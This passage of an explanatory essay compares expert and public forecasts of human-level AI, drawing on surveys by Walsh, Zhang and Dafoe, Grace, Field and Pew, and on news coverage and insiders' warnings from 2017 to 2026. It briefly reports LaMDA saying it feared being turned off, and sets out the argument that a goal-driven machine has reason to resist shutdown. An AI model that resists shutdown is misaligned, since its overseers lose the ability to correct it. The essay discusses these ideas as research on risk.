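| Walsh's roboticists | 2017 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh's readers of The Conversation | 2017 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

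The readers expected a 50% chance of human-level machines 22 years earlier than the AI authors did and 26 years earlier than the roboticists did. The readers also thought more jobs were at risk, an average of 36.5 of the 70, compared with 31.1 for the AI authors and 29.0 for the roboticists.

Walsh's survey is the strongest evidence from these years for the outsider claim. Walsh gave practitioners and outsiders the same questions and the same definition within about two weeks, which neither Müller and Bostrom nor the poll of AAAI Fellows had done. The outsiders gave earlier dates at all three levels of probability, so the result does not depend on a single figure. The AI authors and the roboticists, who work on different problems, did not differ significantly. The roboticists, who work in the same field as Rodney Brooks, gave the latest 50% date.

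Walsh also found that people who expected human-level machines sooner tended to mark more occupations as at risk. Expecting the machines sooner may have led people to foresee more disruption, but an optimistic view of AI in general could also explain both answers.

The trade magazine CIO covered the study under the headline *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion*, with a section called "More knowledge, less fear". Walsh had not asked respondents how afraid they were or tested their knowledge, though he had written that society might have more time to adapt "than the public fear". Someone who expects machines to take over 37 occupations could fear or welcome that.

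The groups also differed modestly over jobs. Answers varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) of about 11 occupations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would have named more occupations than a randomly chosen AI author about 64% of the time.

The 70 occupations came from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, where a small workshop of economists and machine-learning researchers had judged 37 of them to be at risk over the same two decades. The median among Walsh's readers was also 37, so the public agreed with this group, although it disagreed with another panel that included experts.

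The widest disagreement between Walsh's experts and readers concerned economists. In the 2018 journal version of the study, Walsh reports that 39% of the readers but only 12% of the experts expected machines to take over that job. For electrical engineers the figures were 33% and 6%, and for technical writers 54% and 31%. Walsh sided with the experts because he thought machines could do only some parts of these jobs. But predicting what will happen to economists takes knowledge of economics as well as AI, and AI researchers have a clear advantage only in AI.

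### The readers of the poker article

Walsh's public sample is the weak point of his study. He recruited respondents with an article about Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program that was about to beat four of the world's best poker players. The Australian science agency CSIRO republished the article. It begins with a list of games that people have lost to machines, from backgammon in 1979 to Go in 2016. It then says that AI "is starting to take over from humans" in narrow areas, such as reading mammograms, and that the list grows almost weekly. The article ends this account with the Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk, followed by the link to the survey.

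Readers therefore answered just after reading about AI's successes, which may have made human-level machines seem closer. Walsh's article also described weaknesses in the Oxford study and warned that computers would need a few more years to play poker well against four or more opponents. Still, nobody can tell how much of the 22-year gap came from being an outsider and how much came from having just read about Libratus. Walsh could have separated the two effects by showing the article to half of the readers and half of the experts before they answered.

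The readers also chose to take part, and people who click on an article about AI and then judge 70 occupations are probably more interested in the subject than most. Walsh describes the site's readers as young, well off and educated, and 85% of them had a degree. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, he does not seem to have collected any data on their knowledge of AI, so he could only presume that most were not experts. AI Impacts also points out that the table of occupations includes only 473 of the 548 readers who responded, with no explanation for the difference.

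According to the 2017 version of the paper, Walsh sent questionnaires to roboticists until he had at least 100 replies, but he does not say how many he sent. The latest year respondents could choose was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". The experts' 90% dates of 2109 and 2118 therefore depend on which year he used for "after 2100", which he does not state. The 50% dates do not depend on that choice.

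### A representative sample of Americans

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI between 6 and 14 June 2018. They used a nationally representative sample from the polling company YouGov, which avoided the problem of relying on volunteers recruited through a single article. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

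Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how likely machines were to be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028, 2038 and 2068. The median answers were 54%, 70% and 88%. The Centre for the Governance of AI combined the answers using the method of the 2016 researcher survey and found that Americans gave a 50% chance by 2026. The researchers' date was 35 years later, in 2061.

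This suggests that Walsh's poker article does not fully explain the gap he found. Readers of The Conversation gave a later date than Americans in general, so Walsh's sample of educated volunteers may have made the public look more cautious than it was.

The two surveys used different definitions, however, and the public's was easier for machines to meet. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a large gap. They write that a pilot survey in July 2017 gave similar results with the researchers' definition. But the definition they quote from the pilot, computer systems with the intelligence of an average human being, is much less demanding than the researchers' version. The difference in definitions could therefore still explain part of the gap.

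The difference in question format would, if anything, have made the gap between the public's and researchers' forecasts smaller. Zhang and Dafoe used only the fixed-years format, which had produced later dates among researchers, while half of the researchers' combined forecast came from the fixed-probability format.

A more serious worry is that many people may have been guessing. Someone who had no idea what to expect and picked a number near the middle of the scale would seem to expect human-level machines within ten years. The results include a forecast from all 2,000 people, but 18% of them answered "I don't know" when asked whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity. Some of that 18% probably had no real view about the date either.

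Zhang and Dafoe also separated the 195 respondents who had a degree in computer science or engineering from the other 1,805:

| Median chance of high-level machine intelligence | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science or engineering degree | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| No such degree | 54% | 70% | 88% |

People with these degrees gave somewhat later dates, as the outsider claim predicts. But almost all of the difference was in their forecast for 2068, and the two groups' forecasts for the first 20 years were close. Both groups were much closer to each other than to the AI researchers of 2016, who had given only a 10% chance by 2025. If technical education were the main reason for experts' later dates, engineers' forecasts should have been roughly midway between those of the public and the AI researchers. But most engineers have never worked on AI, so experience of AI research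 may still make a large difference.

The American public was more pessimistic than the researchers about the effects of human-level machines. Of the public, 34% expected a harmful effect on humanity, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe placed both groups on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The public averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08. The public expected these machines sooner and was more worried, consistent with the outsider claim, but the gap in worry was only a quarter of a point on a four-point range. The averages also don't show whether the people who gave the earliest dates were the pessimistic ones.

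### The missing question about difficulty

Walsh compared dates, as did Zhang and Dafoe, but none of these surveys measured how hard respondents thought it would be to build a human-level machine. They therefore could not test the outsider claim's explanation for the difference. Walsh wrote that robots and AI still struggled with handling objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language, and he recommended telling the public more about such obstacles. But his questionnaire did not ask about them, so he had no evidence that the readers had overlooked them. A reader could think that common sense is an extremely hard problem and still expect thousands of well-paid engineers to solve it by 2039.

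The 2016 survey of researchers included a question about the difficulty of Stuart Russell's safety problem, in which machines pursue the wrong goals. A third of the researchers who answered thought it was harder than other problems in the field.

The closest evidence about the public is Zhang's (2021) finding in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the public tends to attribute human characteristics to AI, while AI researchers do not. This fits Brooks's argument about mistaking performance for competence, but it does not show that people who make this mistake expect human-level machines sooner. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask practitioners and the public to rate the difficulty of the same problems, then check whether people with similar ratings still gave different dates.

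### Early dates from people close to the goal

Walsh noticed that, among earlier respondents, Müller and Bostrom's experts gave the dates closest to those of his readers, who had just read an article about poker. The match is even closer for the group at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose dates were 2022, 2040 and 2065, compared with 2026, 2039 and 2060 for the readers. The great majority of the conference group did technical work, and their stated aim was to build machines with general intelligence. No group in either survey worked more directly toward that goal, yet their median date was one year later than the readers'.

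Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offers three explanations for AGI researchers' early predictions. They may be too optimistic about their own project, as people often are. They may know something that others in AI don't yet know. Or people who think human-level AI is near may be more likely to choose to work on it. Grace thought that this last effect must account for at least part of the difference between AGI researchers and others in AI, but that the three could not be separated using the available predictions.

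If these researchers had better information, the readers were nearer the truth than Walsh's experts. If they were too optimistic, hands-on work does not reliably teach people how hard the problem is. If selection explains their views, they formed those views before they came close to the work. A defender of the outsider claim could reply that Brooks was talking about people who get products to work, which few researchers on general intelligence had done. That distinction is reasonable, but it changes the claim from one about outsiders to one about which insiders to believe.

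Experience also made little difference to the forecasts of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. If working on AI teaches people how hard it is, those who have done it longer should expect human-level machines later. Grace and her colleagues found no relationship between a researcher's forecast and either years since starting a doctorate or number of citations. The test is limited because most of the researchers were early in their careers, and half had worked in the field for six years or less.

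Where researchers had studied as undergraduates made a much bigger difference. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. This 44-year gap is twice the one between Walsh's AI authors and his readers. Nobody has shown what caused it. It is hard to attribute to technical knowledge, since everyone in both groups had published at the same two conferences, so something else, perhaps culture or the mood of the local industry, can shift people's predictions by decades. The same influence could explain some of the difference between experts and the public.

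### Predictions since 1950

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI, and counted 62 of these as coming from experts and 33 from non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs. In both groups, the most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in roughly 15 to 25 years. Among experts' predictions, 34% (21 of 62) gave a date 16 to 25 years after they were made, compared with 39% (13 of 33) among non-experts'. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

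The comparison was a mistake. When Grace worked with the same data, she found that the spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, but not whether that person was an expert. It listed "expert authority" as the method for 62 predictions. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) concludes that Armstrong and Sotala had read this label as marking the experts, and they agreed. They had therefore counted experts who gave a model or an argument for their date as non-experts. Five people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

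Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AI researchers outside the field of artificial general intelligence gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead in 27% of their predictions. The figure was 54% for researchers in that field, 47% for futurists and only 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in this last group were more than 75 years ahead.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for the predictions made since 2000:

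| Who made the prediction | Median date for human-level AI | Number of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 | 6 |
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 16 |
| Others | 2101 | 6 |

The numbers of predictions come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes how the project removed duplicates and otherwise cleaned up the collection. Each of the two groups of outsiders made only six predictions, so the exact dates mean little. But the futurists expected human-level AI before most AI researchers did, and the other outsiders expected it long after. Harry Collins's idea that distance removes doubt would fit both groups, while the simple outsider claim fits only the futurists.

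AI Impacts found that people who publish predictions of human-level AI give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. It attributes the gap to people being more likely to speak up when they have something exciting to say. Someone who learns about AI from public predictions will therefore tend to see earlier dates than researchers would give in a survey, even when the predictions come from researchers.

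Grace published her correction in 2016, but the original finding is still used. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a later version of Armstrong and Sotala's analysis as evidence that expert predictions about AI are indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

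## How practitioners' warnings and news coverage reached the public, 2017 to 2026

Most people learn what AI researchers predict from the news, and many practitioners blame the news for public fear. The Guardian quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calling coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists say the same in private and complain of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. He compared these complaints with studies of published coverage, which mostly describe it as positive, led by industry and often uncritical.

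### Coverage before ChatGPT

The longest record of news coverage comes from the New York Times. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) draws on more than 3 million of the newspaper's articles from 1986 to 2016, in which over 8,000 paragraphs mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated how optimistic or pessimistic each paragraph was about the future of AI and marked any specific hopes and fears. Over the thirty years, the newspaper published two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. Both kinds became much more common after 2009.

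The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, but such mentions remained rare. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if even one of the three workers marked it, and still found only 231 in thirty years of coverage, fewer than 3 in every 100 paragraphs.

Some of this fear came from practitioners. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the trend with a 2009 article about computer scientists who were alarmed by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, had helped lead that debate.

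In Britain, companies shaped news coverage of AI more than academics or government did. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk, who had been warning about AI since 2014, was mentioned in 12% of the articles, though journalists also had other reasons to write about him.

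Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problems companies said it would solve, from cancer to coffee delivery. In a related analysis, Brennen's team argued that the coverage led readers to expect something close to general intelligence, a set of technologies that could solve almost any problem. If the team is right, readers did overestimate AI, which fits the outsider claim, but they did so after reading what people in the industry had told reporters. The coverage also contained more promises than threats, much like the "wonder brain" headlines about ENIAC in 1946.

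A few researchers also received most of the attention given to experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews a study of thirty years of American and British news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. A famous researcher who changed his mind could therefore reach far more readers than a survey of thousands of his colleagues.

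None of these studies questioned readers. Mostly positive coverage does not prove that the news left people calm, because someone who sees twenty cheerful articles about apps and one about human extinction may remember only the one about extinction.

### Coverage after ChatGPT

To see how the news changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail, so the sample is closer to what the general public saw than a study of the New York Times would be. Software then labelled the situation described in each of about 49,000 sentences, such as someone giving a warning.

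News coverage of AI increased tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT. Articles referred more often to experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in tone. AI researchers issued several prominent warnings in the last ten weeks of the study's sample, which ends on 31 May 2023. Some of the increase in talk of danger probably came from journalists reporting those warnings.

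A gloomy article also does not necessarily reflect a special worry about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each article and judge whether its tone was negative, neutral or positive. The sample included 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 from the same search that were mainly about something else.

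| Region | Articles about AI that were negative | Other articles that were negative |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American journalists wrote more negatively about AI than journalists elsewhere, but they were even more negative about other subjects. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The difference fell to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for the articles' general tone, so about two thirds of the extra caution was associated with a regional habit of negative reporting. The two models agreed only weakly to moderately on which moral keywords were most common, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

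More recent studies also find little sign that fear of extinction dominated the news. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of 498 hand-read articles about AI in Danish companies were positive and 32% were neutral, though one would expect optimism in business news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists covered socioeconomic and environmental harms more than other risks. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy.

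According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers in a study compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Practitioners had themselves compared AI to nuclear war in 2023.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream media between January 2022 and July 2025, and only 4,813 from sources that fact-checkers had identified as frequent spreaders of false information. These are counts of articles, not readers, but they make it unlikely that fringe websites were the main source of the public's ideas about AI.

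### Warnings from inside the field

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed that its chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine's job was to test whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. When he asked what it was afraid of, LaMDA said it had a deep fear of being turned off. Google said the evidence did not support his belief, and fired him the following month. LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people and fictional machines often express such fears, so its answer was weak evidence that it felt anything.

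Lemoine worked at Google, which made LaMDA, but he dealt with it mainly by talking to it, so his position was closer to that of Weizenbaum's secretary than to Weizenbaum's. He wanted Google to respect LaMDA's wishes, including by asking for its consent before experimenting on it, and wasn't predicting that AI would harm people.

The warnings of 2023 came from people with much stronger technical credentials. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. Musk signed the letter, as did Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind systems such as GPT-4.

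On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He changed his mind because thousands of identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by combining the changes to their internal settings, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language. He had come to think that this might make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence.

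Hinton's case supports one part of the outsider claim and contradicts another. He became alarmed when he moved his predicted dates earlier, so his fear did depend partly on an early date. But few people knew more about neural networks than he did, and he changed the dates because of that knowledge.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). That July, 70% of 1,001 American voters in a YouGov poll agreed with the statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates,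 about 40% agreed with it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in polls, so the 70% may include many who had given the matter little thought.

In 2017, Rodney Brooks said that the people giving such warnings did not work in AI. After May 2023, this was not true of the best-known people giving them.

Insiders' warnings continued. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That October, Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about risks including AI systems acting against their makers' intentions and dictators using AI to hold on to power.

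Other warnings were more measured, such as the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts and nominees from over 30 countries. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of predictions that AI will soon become superintelligent. It has a chapter on losing control of AI. The report describes some risks as already causing documented harm and others as uncertain but potentially severe, and concludes that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

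Some leaders of the top laboratories also expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The people making these forecasts, which readers came across in 2026, were at the centre of the technical work.

### What researchers in general thought in 2023

Brooks's defenders could still reply that a few famous people do not speak for the field. The best evidence on the rest of the field is a survey Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. They received responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. As in 2016, the team kept the invitation vague and offered payment.

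The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027, twenty years before the 50% date of 2047. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely various disasters were:

| Question | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 16.2% |
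| Chance that people's inability to control future advanced AI will cause it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

On the first question, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. On the other three, between 41% and 51% gave extinction or a similar loss of power at least a 10% chance. This kind of fear was therefore common among practitioners, though few thought disaster was the most likely outcome. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

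These percentages are imprecise. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, but the median answer was 10% for the first and 5% for the second. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of losing control probably brought a vivid scenario to mind.

The survey results also suggest that early dates are not the main cause of fear. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' 50% date moved 13 years earlier, but the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median answers to the extinction questions asked in both years did not change. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

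The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, about 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. But 70% wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority.

### Dissent, and the charge that warnings are marketing

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed with his fellow prize-winners. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates of p(doom), the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. LeCun's is 0%, Hinton's is about 50%, and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two longtime researchers on AI risk, are almost 100%. Hinton and LeCun both helped invent modern neural networks, so they cannot differ because one of them doesn't know how hard AI is to build.

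LeCun argued that language models, which learn from text, lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has, so human-level AI would need new kinds of systems. He also argued that the wish to dominate others comes from our evolution as a social species and not from intelligence, so a machine would not have it unless people built it in. He said engineers would design safe systems step by step, as they had done with jet engines.

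People who worry about AI answer the point about domination by arguing that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of machines with different goals to pursue the same useful sub-goals. This tendency does not require a wish for power. The two sides disagree about whether it will appear in real systems and whether engineers can reliably prevent it.

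Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but objected to the emphasis on extinction. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a 2021 paper about the dangers of language models said in response to the pause letter that it neglected harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic", argues that stories about extinction distract from discrimination and from AI's use of energy and water.

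The warnings also aroused suspicion because many came from people who sold AI. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Strict rules might also benefit the company if smaller competitors could not afford to comply. In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to control regulation for their own benefit.

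Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, which did not fit Ng's explanation that commercial interest was behind the fear. Bengio, a university professor, did not fit it either. If Ng were right, researchers in industry should give higher estimates of the risk of extinction than those in universities, but in Grace and colleagues' survey the median was 5% in both groups. Their answers were anonymous, so they had little to gain from exaggerating.

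This evidence clears the field as a whole but not individual executives, because a sincere chief executive and a calculating one might use the same words, and one person can be both. Amodei's forecast about office jobs could be an honest warning and still help to sell software that does office work. Executives may also sound more certain in public than in the laboratory, as Brown and Michael's transplant scientists did. Readers therefore have good reason to discount an executive's predicted dates more heavily than a retired professor's.

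### Whether calm experts know the arguments

In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Field (2025) examined this difference more closely in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed about 1,090 people who had published in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academics, and about one in ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through the fellowship that funded his study.

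Severin Field asked participants how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. All of them knew what machine-learning algorithms were, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it fairly well or well. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to follow one of two patterns. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and thought that people could always switch off a badly behaved system, that future AI would have no goals of its own, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw future AI as an agent that might escape control.

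Experts familiar with safety ideas were more likely to hold the second view. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some experts' scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

This reverses the deficit model, since here the calm people are the ones who lack knowledge. But Field's data also support Brooks a little, because the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. The gap was clearest on difficult ideas such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

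But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some of this link may exist because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers and to choose to work on them.

Field also ran an experiment to test whether learning the arguments changes minds. He randomly assigned participants to read a short passage by Stuart Russell on the danger of giving machines the wrong goals, by the computer scientist Bill Joy on new technologies in general, or by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on a dramatic near future. A fourth group read a Wired article that did not mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had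 similar effects. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, if experts were calm mainly because they didn't know the arguments, a clear explanation from a leading AI researcher should have moved them more.

About 77% of participants, including many who thought that others exaggerated catastrophic risks, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them.

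### What warnings do to the people who hear them

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested Weiss-Blatt's concern that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025, they report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, headlines about present problems such as bias and false information, or headlines about AI's benefits.

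In the experiments, headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms whatever they read, so news about extinction cannot be the main source of the public's unease. The experiments only measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. They cannot show what years of such news would do, or whether politicians and journalists, whose time is limited, neglect one danger when they attend to another.

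Hearing the argument at greater length had a larger effect on some people. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

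Kestin and Soares asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power if companies continued to develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the arguments for existential risk:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
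|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing before. The groups had given similar estimates at the start, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with people who already knew the case. By the end, the newcomers gave the highest estimates and had gained the most confidence in their answers. They had heard one strong case and had no earlier arguments to weigh it against, which may explain both changes. This fits Collins's expectation that people who hear a single simplified account become surer than those who have followed the dispute for longer.

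The fall among the experts was two people out of ten, which could easily be chance. The experts were also self-described experts on the arguments about existential risk, and did not necessarily build AI. The results therefore cannot show that technical knowledge protects people from alarm.

The audience was far from typical. Half gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 40–60% chance before the talk, while the median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%. People who attend an evening lecture on a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and the 2023 survey question did not ask researchers to suppose that companies would proceed unimpeded. Soares was both the speaker and a study author, and some attendees may have felt they should agree with him. No comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody questioned the audience again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

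## Expert and public expectations compared, 2024 to 2026

The best recent evidence on what experts and the public expect of AI comes from two American projects that asked both groups the same questions. The Pew Research Center did this once, in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute has done it about once a month since June 2025.

### Pew's survey of experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults belonged to a standing panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every American adult a chance of being selected. To find the experts, Pew listed people living in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. It emailed 7,933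 of them, and about 13% completed the survey.

Many of these experts may not have been practitioners. The list of events included NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but also a trade show on AI and big data, a summit on AI in finance and a university conference on policy and law. Anyone whose work related to AI in any way could take part, so a bank manager who had given a talk about chatbots might have qualified. The final invitations also stressed the topic, whereas Grace's team had hidden it to avoid attracting people with strong views. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the field. The figures therefore describe only those who replied.

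| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| It will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| It will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| It will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| It will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| It will cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
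| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| It will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| It will have a positive effect on the news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The public was much gloomier than the experts, as the outsider claim predicts. Only 17% of the public expected a positive effect, but just 35% expected a negative one. Another 33% expected equally good and bad effects, and 16% were unsure.

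Pew did not ask when AI would reach any given level of ability, so the survey cannot show whether the public was pessimistic because it expected these abilities to arrive soon. Two other questions come closest. In one, 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of the experts called this unlikely. That fits Brooks's argument that outsiders overestimate what machines can do. But in the other, only 17% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive, compared with 74% of the experts.

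The answers about jobs are similarly mixed. Most of the public expected fewer jobs overall, but only 33% expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 62% of the experts. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers (38% against 23%). The public was more pessimistic about teachers and doctors, and the two groups agreed about cashiers and journalists. If the public feared for jobs because it overestimated machines, it should also have been more likely than the experts to expect losses in truck driving, which companies had been trying to automate for years.

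Experts were at least as worried as the public about some harms. About 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were more likely to expect AI to damage elections (61%, against 50% of the public). Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The large differences were over job loss, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts, and people losing touch with each other, which highly concerned 57% of the public and 37% of experts.

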